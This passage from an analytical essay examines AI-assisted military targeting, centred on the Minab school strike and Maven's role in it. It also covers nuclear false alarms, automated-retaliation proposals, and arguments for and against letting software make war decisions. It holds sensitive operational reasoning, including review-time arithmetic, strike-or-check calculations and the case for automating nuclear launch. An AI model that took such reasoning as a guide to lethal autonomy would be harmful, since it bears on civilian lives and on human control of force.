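Albergotti's military experts say that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. On that evidence, the case meets the test for framing, because a correct entry would have changed the decision. The failure began as a data error, since the label was false by 2026, but the label also determined how everyone who relied on it later understood the situation. A planner who sees a site labeled as a naval facility asks which weapon would destroy it and how soon, and has no reason to ask when children will be there.

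The building in the earlier example at least came with a figure of 55%. A stored category may have no indication of uncertainty, and it won't look less certain as it ages unless the database shows when a person last confirmed it.

Mistakes like the one at Minab, where an analyst's correction failed to reach the people who needed it, can happen without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the relevant databases still had the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target and tried to raise the alarm, but this did not stop the strike.

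However, AI can make an old mistake more dangerous. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. The best available answer comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that the records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Maven therefore helped to turn a classification made by people into a proposed target.

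### Three explanations of the failure

The early reports mostly blamed people. In March, The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list, and officials told the New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who missed the school or failed to record it. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error because it can process far more information. Albergotti also argues that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike.

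That is plausible, but Central Command does not appear to have used AI that way. Maven was already running in the headquarters, but a system set up to rank targets and match them with aircraft will not necessarily search the web for evidence that a target is a school, even if the underlying technology could easily do so.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) holds the whole decision process responsible. Crootof points to American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. In both cases, operators read ambiguous information as confirming that the target was legitimate. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon later hired about 166 people to reduce such harm,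 but eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

Crootof also cites the USS Vincennes as a case of automation bias and says the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner, but a crew member had supplied the label. This matters for Minab because officers may treat a label on the screen as the machine's finding even if a person entered it.

It is unclear how much the staff cuts contributed. A US official told NPR that Central Command had only one person left working on reducing civilian casualties, but the reporter stressed that nobody could say the cuts had directly caused the strike. Current and former staff of the programme told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented deaths in Iran. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which it linked to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

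Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets, which had taken hours in earlier wars, now took minutes.

| Account | Main cause of the strike | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti's sources | Analysts missed the school or did not record it | None in the error; AI might have caught it |
| Crootof | A flawed process for selecting targets | If used, it can add speed, scale and overconfidence |
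| Bloomberg's sources, in EconoTimes | An outdated record, too much confidence in Maven and no assessment by civilian-harm specialists | Recommended the site to human decision-makers |

Bloomberg's account deserves the most weight because it came later and its sources took part in the review. But those sources are anonymous, and "too much confidence" could mean anything from skipping a required check to not thinking of an extra one.

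This may not have been automation bias in the strict sense, because no account of the strike mentions contrary evidence on the reviewers' screens. More likely, the reviewers did not look for contrary evidence. An officer might reasonably have assumed that a system drawing on so many sources had already compared them. In that case, telling officers to be more sceptical would help only if it led them to consult a source outside Maven.

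The three explanations are compatible. Analysts left a false entry in place, the process allowed a strike without a fresh check, and Maven moved the entry quickly from the archive to the day's proposals. It is unknown whether a slower, human-compiled list would have spared the school. The site had been on file for years, so a staff working by hand could easily have chosen it too. But compiling the list by hand would have taken hours, and in that time someone might have checked the site on a map.

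### The unpublished inquiry

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to lawmakers cited by KEYT, the general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held on to it. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In mid-July, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) noted in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the Pentagon had still issued no official statement on the bombing.

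By October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings or announced a release date. That day David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said that in his own assessment a person had made the final decision.

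The missing details would show how much control the approvers had. They include how long anyone looked at the site, whether anyone asked for vetting, and whether the approving officer saw a single building, a whole compound or a line in a table.

### Review time per target

Congress discussed the speed of AI targeting at a hearing on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI.

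The figures below assume 1,000 targets that each get an equal share of attention, with no breaks and no time spent on anything else. The staffing levels are hypothetical.

| Who reviews 1,000 targets | Working time available | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 12 hours | 43 seconds |
| One commander, without sleep | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Ten reviewers, dividing the list | 12 hours each | 7 minutes |
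| Fifty reviewers, dividing the list over two days | 24 hours each | 72 minutes |

No single commander could examine so many targets properly. In a 12-hour day, a commander could spend 14 minutes on each of the hardest fifty, but a person or system would first have to choose those fifty, and would probably leave out a site that had been wrongly labeled with high confidence.

The time a reviewer has for each building also depends on whether an approval covers one building or a whole compound. Amnesty International counted 13 buildings, the school and 12 other structures. If planners treated the compound as one target, a reviewer with seven minutes would have had about 32 seconds for each building.

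Even so, a shortage of time does not fully explain why the school was missed. If comparing a recent image with an old one and searching a public map takes ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, which 14 people could finish in one 12-hour shift. Most of the fixed sites had been on file for years, so staff could have done much of this work before the war. The check would not settle every case, but it should find a school with its own website.

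Small AI-assisted targeting cells leave less room for such checks. With 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, a cell of 2,000 people, about the size of the 2003 cell described earlier, would have 24 hours of staff time for each target. The Army's newer cell of 20 would have a little over 14 minutes, and ten minutes of checking would use up most of that. The smaller cell is more efficient because it removes staff work, but some of that work may have given people a chance to notice mistakes.

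Lack of staff time explains even less of the reported practice in Gaza. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in 17 shifts of 12 hours. At ten minutes each, the job would take 17 officers about a month, and a large army could easily spare them. Ten minutes might not be enough to decide whether a person is a militant, which is usually harder than recognising a school. But if Abraham's sources are right, the army set the length of review by policy and did not have to cut it to 20 seconds to get through the names.

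Time is a more serious constraint for targets that appear during the fighting, since staff cannot check them months ahead. But extra time is of little use to reviewers who do not know what to look for, and skilled reviewers can be scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

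### Changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

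These changes address the failure in Minab more directly than requiring another person's approval would, because they can give the reviewer evidence that did not come from the target database. They also support Albergotti's argument that AI could have caught the mistake. Their value will depend partly on how many warnings Maven produces. If each warning takes an hour to resolve, staff need 50 hours when Maven flags 5% of 1,000 targets and 400 hours when it flags 40%. With the heavier workload, some will start dismissing warnings to keep up.

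Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative database by itself, for the good reason that software able to rewrite the records might introduce its own errors. A person therefore has to act on each warning and also change the entry. An analyst acted on a warning in 2019, but the old label was still in the database seven years later.

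## Arguments for ceding decision authority

Human approval did not save the school in Minab. One response is to give approvers more time and better evidence. Another is to let software decide more. Supporters of the second response cite speed, the quality of machine decisions, the weakness of last-minute approval and competition with rivals.

A commander who cedes authority to software may let it carry out an action the commander has chosen, choose an action within limits the commander has set, or define the problem to be solved. An argument that justifies one of these may not justify the others.

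### Speed

The argument from speed has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some attacks arrive before a person can assess them and choose a response.
2. A response that comes too late is worth little or nothing.
3. Software can respond in time, and its mistakes cost less than failing to respond.
4. The commander should therefore let the software respond.

Navies act on this argument when they put a ship's defensive guns in automatic mode. A missile flying at 900 metres per second that appears on radar 20 kilometres away will reach the ship in 22 seconds. If the gun needs 10 seconds to aim and fire, the crew has 12 seconds to decide, and less for each missile if several arrive together. The captain can decide beforehand when to switch the gun to automatic, but nobody has time to judge each missile properly. The argument holds here as long as the software can tell missiles from aircraft. Patriot's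 software mistook aircraft for missiles in the crowded skies of 2003, so premise 3 needs testing even in missile defence.

Premise 1 is false for most deliberate strikes. In Minab, for example, the targets were buildings, and the attacking force had chosen the day. The decision is harder when a target may soon leave, because another check could prevent a terrible mistake but could also give the target time to escape.

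Whether to check a target before striking depends on five quantities. Let p be the chance that the target is wrong, c the share of such mistakes that a check would catch, and L the harm of striking a wrong target. Let V be the value of striking a right target, and d the chance of losing that target during the check. Checking is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents, pcL, is greater than the expected value lost by checking, (1 − p)dV. The hypothetical figures below set p at 5%, c at 80% and L at 100.

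| Target | V | d | Harm prevented | Value lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed building | 10 | 1% | 4 | 0.1 | Check |
| Vehicle about to leave | 10 | 50% | 4 | 4.75 | Strike now, narrowly |
| Incoming missile | 100 | 100% | 4 | 95 | Fire now |

The argument can therefore extend to some strikes. But if the chance of a wrong target rises from 5% to 6%, checking the vehicle becomes the better choice, by 4.8 to 4.7, so somebody has to know the error rate to within a percentage point. Even when striking without a check is better, the software does not have to make the decision, because an officer could approve the strike in ten seconds.

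### False alarms of nuclear attack

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Detecting and confirming an attack uses part of that time, so a leader who wants to respond before the missiles land has only minutes to choose. By then, an early-warning system, whether or not it uses AI, has already framed the decision by classifying the event as an attack, counting the missiles and estimating when they will arrive.

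On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a Soviet strike. US bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an airborne command post took off (Kimball, 2019). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* explains that a technician had put a training tape into a computer, which sent the data to the main warning centres. The Pentagon's investigator could not reproduce the fault. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers cancelled the alert because neither the satellites that watch for launches nor the radars that track warheads showed an attack.

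A faulty computer chip caused another false warning on 3 June 1980. A phone call about one of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to ring Carter when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missile launches. The warning system reported one launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, although it would not have picked up any missiles until minutes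 later.

It is uncertain how much depended on Petrov. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that he chose not to report the warning to his superiors. But Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says the system may have sent it to the General Staff automatically, since his later account suggests they were calling him for more information. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* notes that people often disagree about how close such incidents came to war.

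In 1979, the officers compared evidence from separate sensors. A computer could have done the same, so that case does not prove that only people can catch false alarms. Petrov's reasoning is a better argument for keeping a person involved. He compared the warning with his own idea of how a nuclear war would begin, which the software did not do. Engineers rewrote the program to filter out the reflections that caused the false alarm, but only after it had revealed the problem.

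How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is real only about 1% of the time. In a crisis where the daily chance is 1 in 100, the same alarm is real about 91% of the time. An automatic launch system would therefore need a good assessment of the political situation as well as good sensors.

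### Automating nuclear launch

The Soviet Union partly automated its retaliation with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, its sensors looked for radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure that indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the system detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. Because the system reacted to explosions instead of warnings, sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it.

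Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. New weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, leave less time to respond, and a surprise attack could cut off the leadership before it ordered retaliation. An enemy who expected to prevent retaliation this way might be tempted to attack, and an automatic response would remove that temptation.

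The argument for automating nuclear launch assumes that retaliation depends on a decision within minutes. If submarines can survive an attack and still receive orders, a leader can wait until the facts are clear. A state could make its forces and communications harder to destroy instead of automating the launch, though this is harder for a state with few forces that could survive an attack. An AI launch system would also have little relevant training data, since no one has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

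A more modest use of AI is to improve early warning. If AI reduced false alarms and detected real attacks sooner, leaders would have more time. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. More accurate warning is one of the opportunities, and it does not require giving up the decision to launch.

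Automation might also make nuclear threats more believable. A threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation. Software would carry out the threat anyway, unless its programmers had designed it to take retaliation into account. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve or crash.

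Suppose the payoffs in a game of chicken are 1 for winning, -1 for losing, -100 for a crash, and 0 for each driver if both swerve. A driver who throws out the steering wheel makes the other swerve and gains 1. But the expected gain disappears if the chance of crashing by accident anyway exceeds about 1%. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the effect on British participants with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin controls the launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically.

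In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it did not significantly reduce support for defying it. The third experiment surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Their estimates of the chance of nuclear use were nearly the same for both versions of the threat, at 39.1% and 38.5%, but support for defying the threat was about 9 percentage points lower when it was automated.

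The results suggest that automation could give a leader some extra leverage, though the size and form of the effect varied. The scenario was favourable to automation, because participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real opponent may have no way to verify a setting in secret software. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that other states may find such systems tempting, but they do not recommend them.

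### Government commitments on nuclear weapons

According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom had affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons as of July 2026. India and Pakistan had made similar statements. The factsheet lists none from Israel or North Korea.

These statements are not binding. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that governments have found it easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renounce it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by terms such as "human control". Russia has opposed the use of "meaningful human control"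 in international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association. The Trump administration made a similar promise in May 2026. "Informing" extends these commitments beyond the launch itself and could cover early warning and the preparation of options, but states have not agreed on what a human must do at those stages. The Arms Control Association's *AI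 and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that algorithms may give commanders a list of responses that omits more creative solutions. A president who kept sole authority to launch could still be choosing from that list.

### Quality

Supporters of machine judgement make a different case, which applies even when there is plenty of time:

1. In many military tasks, software identifies, predicts or plans better than officers do.
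2. Fatigue, fear, anger and a desire for revenge make human decisions worse, and software has none of these.
3. The better decision-maker should decide.
4. Commanders should therefore cede to software the decisions that it makes better.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler attributes the point about emotions to advocates who believe machines may be morally superior to people in war. Filler disagrees, but thinks refusing to use AI can be wrong. A commander who rejects a more precise, carefully limited system in favour of a less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm. For example, if officers misidentify 5% of targets and software misidentifies 3%, officers would misidentify about 20 more targets over 1,000 strikes.

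Comparing the software with unaided officers leaves out officers who check the software's work. If they catch a third of its mistakes, the error rate falls to 2%, which is better than either achieves alone. They will also reject some correct targets. But showing that software outperforms unaided officers does not establish that it should decide alone.

Premise 1 also depends on what "better" means. The Air Force's planning trials support it if "better" means better at producing workable plans, but commanders want more from a plan than that. Suppose plan A would destroy 80% of an enemy brigade and drive 20,000 civilians from their homes, while plan B would destroy 50% and displace 2,000. Software may predict these numbers much more accurately than a staff could. Plan A is better only if destroying another 30% of the brigade justifies displacing another 18,000 people. Ministers, generals and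 allies may disagree about this, and more accurate predictions won't resolve the disagreement.

When everyone agrees on the aim, the argument for ceding decisions to AI because it makes better ones is strong. If a commander wants to get fuel to three airfields by morning with the fewest trucks, and software reliably finds the best routes, an officer has little reason to choose them. The commander should still be able to change the aim if one of the airfields comes under attack.

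Software's lack of fear and anger may also matter less than it seems, because people set the limits it applies and may be afraid or angry when they do. The Israeli order that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike dates from 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack. A system given such a limit might apply it thousands of times.

Filler objects that although machines do not seek revenge, they cannot recognise mercy either. A system can also cause harm while working as designed. For instance, one that learned from city data to treat certain behaviour as hostile may flag ordinary farmers. A low error rate in one place is therefore weak evidence about the error rate elsewhere. This does not show that people are better, since soldiers new to a region make similar mistakes.

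### Deliberating about going to war

Better advice might be particularly valuable when leaders are deciding whether to start a war. A small group usually makes this decision, sometimes after an attack and with little sleep. Senior commanders tell them which military options are realistic, relying partly on intuition. Intuition is most reliable when people have made many similar decisions and learned how they turned out, but few commanders have advised on starting more than one or two wars.

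AI could help without making the decision. It could compare plans using more information about terrain, weather and forces than advisers could consider in the same time. It could run simulations to test an assumption that advisers favour, or draw diagrams that make a complicated situation easier to picture. It could also use smartwatch data to warn advisers when they were too tired to judge well. Advisers working without AI are often exhausted and have biases of their own, so this help could improve their discussion.

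However, software that saves time by reducing ten possible plans to three also frames the choice. Filler is more concerned about predictions. If a system gives a high probability of an imminent attack, leaders may feel compelled to strike first. A single percentage can also make an uncertain situation seem better understood than it is.

The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviets gave it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

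It is safer for AI systems to run simulations and raise objections than to forecast war. Leaders can judge whether an objection makes sense, but they have far less basis for judging a claim that an attack is 80% likely, because there are too few comparable cases to test such forecasts.

### Earlier control

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that militaries put human control in the wrong place. His argument has this structure:

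1. In the final moments before a strike, an operator has no more information than the system, less ability to process it, and more stress.
2. Last-minute override is therefore an unreliable way to correct the system's mistakes.
3. People can decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians.
4. A well-designed system will apply that balance more consistently than operators would.
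5. The main human decisions should therefore go into the design.

Santoro gives the example of soldiers or a drone crew who spot a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. The van could be carrying explosives or a family. Its colour alone means little, so they look at how it is moving, what time it is, how close it is to known threats and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Critics say only a person at the scene can judge such details. Santoro replies that if the clues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model.

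The system also needs a threshold for acting. If a command considers killing a family nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the system should strike only when the probability that the target is an attacker is above 90%. Commanders, lawyers and political leaders can debate that ratio at length before an operation. Without a common rule, one tired crew might fire at 70% while another holds back at 95%.

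Santoro also considers the objection that combat is too varied for a model to learn. He asks why one person under extreme pressure would do better in a situation so new that a system trained on extensive data cannot interpret it.

The reply works only if the person has the same information and choices as the system. A soldier may be able to phone a nearby unit, or may recognise the driver. The crew could also follow the van instead of deciding whether to strike it. In an unfamiliar situation, a person can prevent a disaster without identifying the van correctly, because realising that the rule may not apply is reason enough to wait. Designers could make the system refer unfamiliar cases to an officer, but that would bring back a human decision near the end.

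Petrov corrected a machine under the kind of pressure Santoro describes. But one success is little evidence of how often people succeed, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not correct theirs. Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has only the system's screen to go on, as the officers reviewing Lavender's names reportedly did.

Lavender also shows that earlier control can be weak. Commanders reportedly set a threshold for it that could affect thousands of people at once, so they needed good evidence about errors and enough time to consider the choice. Deciding earlier makes both possible but does not guarantee them.

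Santoro would keep human operators to monitor the system for signs of general failure, such as a change in the pattern of strikes. Such a failure could take a long time to notice. Suppose the share of wrong targets rises from 2% to 6%. After 50 strikes, there is still about a one in five chance that no more than one was wrong, even if investigators correctly identify every mistake. Monitoring is therefore better suited to frequent, low-risk decisions than to strikes.

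### Encoding the commander's intent

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano take the idea of earlier control further by proposing to build the commander's intent into the software, so that it guides every automated choice. They agree that approval at the end comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets. But asking a person to approve every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI useful.

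The SYNTHComm model is explained by analogy to an audio equaliser, which can turn the bass up and the treble down. In SYNTHComm, the low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term goals. The high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. A(f) represents how strongly an AI agent tends towards behaviour at each frequency, and a weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens that tendency. Applying W to A gives S(f), the system's actual behaviour.

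Suppose software controls a drone that is protecting a convoy. Its tendency to stay with the convoy has a strength of 5, and its tendency to chase a new contact has a strength of 10. Multiplying the second strength by 0.3 reduces it to 3, so the drone stays. Multiplying it by 0.6 instead reduces it only to 6, so the drone chases the contact. Whoever chose the multiplier has largely decided the drone's movement, even though nobody has to approve it.

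This would address the framing problem directly, since people would set the priorities before the software produced any options. It would also be quick. But the essay reports no test of the model and does not explain how to turn an instruction such as "keep the road open for refugees" into weights. Most commanders would need engineers to do this, and might not notice if the engineers had misunderstood them.

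A more basic objection is that commanders cannot specify their intent for every situation in advance. Just 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark or whether a ceasefire is in force, produce more than a million combinations, so designers have to rely on general rules and test a small sample. Software that has only the weights has no other basis for a decision, so it cannot depart from an order that no longer serves its purpose, as a human subordinate can.

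SYNTHComm's distinction between slow and fast changes may make this worse. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire, the operation's purpose changes at once. But the model treats purpose as slow-changing and protects it from rapid local events, so someone would have to update the encoded intent quickly. Annett and Giordano allow for weights that change with context, but designers must first anticipate which contexts matter.

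A language model could read the commander's intent as ordinary text and apply it to situations nobody had foreseen. That would reduce the need to assign weights to objectives, but the model would be interpreting what the commander wanted. The commander might not learn whether its interpretation was good until seeing the result.

Filler defends a narrower arrangement, in which a commander authorises a system to attack specific types of target within set limits. If the system stays within those limits, the commander has delegated execution and remains responsible. The argument is most convincing for a short operation in a small area, where the commander can foresee more of what might happen.

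### Competition

The argument from competition starts with what other countries will do:

1. Rivals will cede military decisions to software.
2. Forces that cede decisions will defeat forces that do not.
3. Defeat is worse than the risks of ceding.
4. A state should therefore cede decisions too.

Filler describes competitive pressure in the United States, where people fear that China's use of AI will make hesitation dangerous. Filler also warns that this pressure can lead armed forces to deploy systems before they understand the systems' limits. Annett and Giordano appeal to competition when they call for quick action on their proposal, although they intend the proposal to strengthen human guidance.

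A simple game shows when the conclusion follows. Two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or cede decisions to software. Each starts with a payoff of 3. A state that cedes alone gains 2 from its speed, and its restrained rival loses 2. If both cede, their advantages cancel out. Each state that cedes also lowers both states' payoffs by 1, because it creates a risk of accidental war. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff.

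| | State B restrains | State B cedes |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A cedes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A does better by ceding decision authority to AI, whether or not State B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if B cedes. B faces the same choice, so both cede and get 1, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, the argument that one-sided restraint loses is correct.

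The result changes if accidents are more serious. Suppose each state that cedes creates a risk that lowers both states' payoffs by 3 instead of 1. State A then gets 2 by ceding alone, less than the 3 it gets if both restrain. If B cedes, A gets −2 by restraining and −3 by ceding too. Restraint is better in both cases, even without an agreement. Nuclear launch probably resembles this version, at least for states whose forces can survive an attack, because a mistaken launch could destroy both countries.

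Better defence can have the same effect by making speed less valuable. If both states protect their command posts and spread out their forces, a fast attack might add only 0.5 to the attacker's payoff and subtract 0.5 from the other side's. With the original accident loss of 1, neither state then has a reason to cede. A state whose rival restrains gets 3 by restraining and 2.5 by ceding, and a state whose rival cedes gets 1.5 by restraining and 1 by ceding.

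An agreement can also work if the states expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose each state keeps the agreement until it catches the other cheating, after which both cede authority permanently. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until it is caught and 1 a year afterwards, compared with 3 a year for keeping the agreement. If each state values next year at 80% of this year, cheating leaves a state worse off if it is caught within four years, but better off if it is caught after five.

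Discovery is the difficult part because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer reads a recommendation before approving it. The wider political situation is also poor, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements on AI. Armed forces take years to build new technology into their training and routines, so an agreement could remain useful even though the technology changes quickly. Because commercial companies develop much of this technology, some testing standards are already public, and governments can refer to them without revealing secrets. The Arms Control Association proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such measures could be worth adopting even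 if compliance cannot be fully verified, since they reduce a state's own risk of an accident.

Premise 2 also needs more evidence. Perry World House argues that military advantage more often comes from integrating technology into an organisation than from inventing it. A state could use AI extensively to process intelligence and check plans while its commanders kept the important choices. If that worked as well as ceding those choices to AI, competition would be a reason to use AI but not to give up authority. The faster side could even end up worse off if its software reacted to decoys.

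### How much authority each argument justifies

The table shows what each argument, at its strongest, can support. Execution means carrying out a person's choice. A choice within a frame means selecting a target or plan under aims and limits that people have set.

| Argument | Execution | Choice within a frame | The frame itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes | When waiting for a person would defeat the purpose, as in missile defence | No |
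| Quality | Yes | When people agree on the aim and can measure the results | No |
| Earlier control | Yes | In situations that the designers could foresee | No, because people have to set it |
| Competition | When one-sided restraint would lose | When one-sided restraint would lose | Only in theory |

In missile defence, the software classifies each radar track and may choose when to fire. People still control how the problem is framed if they understand and approve the categories the software uses, the area it defends and the conditions for automatic mode. The Patriot crews in 2003 used criteria that others had chosen for a different kind of airspace, so they had ceded more authority than the need for speed could justify.

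The argument that AI makes better decisions is hard to extend to framing the problem, because nobody can say which decision-maker is better without first choosing a measure of success. Software can show that the chosen measure has bad consequences, and people may then change it. Santoro's argument, like Annett and Giordano's, depends on people making these choices carefully before an operation begins.

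Competition could in theory justify letting software define a state's aims and problems if states that did so consistently defeated those that did not. There is no evidence of this, and such an arrangement would probably carry the highest risk of accidental war, since a mistake about what was happening would affect every later decision. None of the writers discussed here recommends it, though a headquarters could drift into it.

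## Arguments against ceding decision authority

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about using machines that act too fast for anyone to interfere. He wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that users had better be sure the purpose they put into such a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a machine trained on war games, which would pursue whatever the rules counted as victory. If the rules left out something the country cared about, the machine could win under those rules at the cost of the nation's survival.

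The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, whose program had learned to play draughts, replied to Wiener that machines have no will and produce only what people have put into them. Wiener could have agreed, since he was worried about what people would put in. Later arguments against ceding military decisions develop both parts of Wiener's warning, that people may give software the wrong purpose and that they may be unable to take back control.

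### Judgment about aims

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. Judgment means assigning a value to each outcome. In the building example, the 15% chance of a clinic is a prediction, and the value of −60 for striking one is a judgment.

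One argument against ceding decision authority comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to put on it. Likewise, when software makes predictions cheaper, an armed force makes more of them, and somebody has to decide what each one means for the operation. On this argument, human judgment becomes more valuable as AI improves. A later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), adds that war may not supply the good data and clear judgment that AI needs, and sorts military work by these two conditions.

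| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment is easy to define | Software can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon misidentifies a target |
| Judgment is difficult | People and software work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that software can apply human judgment if people can state in advance exactly when to take an action. A single decision at the top could then cover thousands of cases. When people cannot do this, someone, often a junior officer far from headquarters, has to judge each prediction as it arrives.

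In Denzel's view, an objective has priority because somebody with authority gave it priority, not because software discovered its importance in the data.

One answer is that software can learn what a commander wants. In the earlier choice between two plans, destroying another 30% of an enemy brigade would displace another 18,000 people, or 600 people for each percentage point. If a commander has approved plans that displaced 200 people per point and rejected plans that displaced 400, software with no values of its own can predict that the commander will reject the more destructive plan too.

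However, software can correctly infer a commander's values from past choices only if it has a record of what the commander saw. Suppose the commander in the building example saw "command post, 55%" and ordered the strike. If the software is designed to assume that the commander knew about all four possibilities, it will infer that striking a clinic counts as −33 at worst, because any larger penalty would have made the strike a bad choice. The commander's real figure is −60. A badly framed decision can therefore distort the values that software applies to the next one.

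Priorities also change. If refugees begin to destabilise an allied country, the commander may decide that even 50 displaced people per point is too many. Records of past choices won't contain that decision until the commander makes it. Denzel's argument still holds as a claim about who is entitled to set the aims, though not as a claim about what software can do. Under this argument, a commander could still deliberately adopt a set of learned values and take responsibility for the results.

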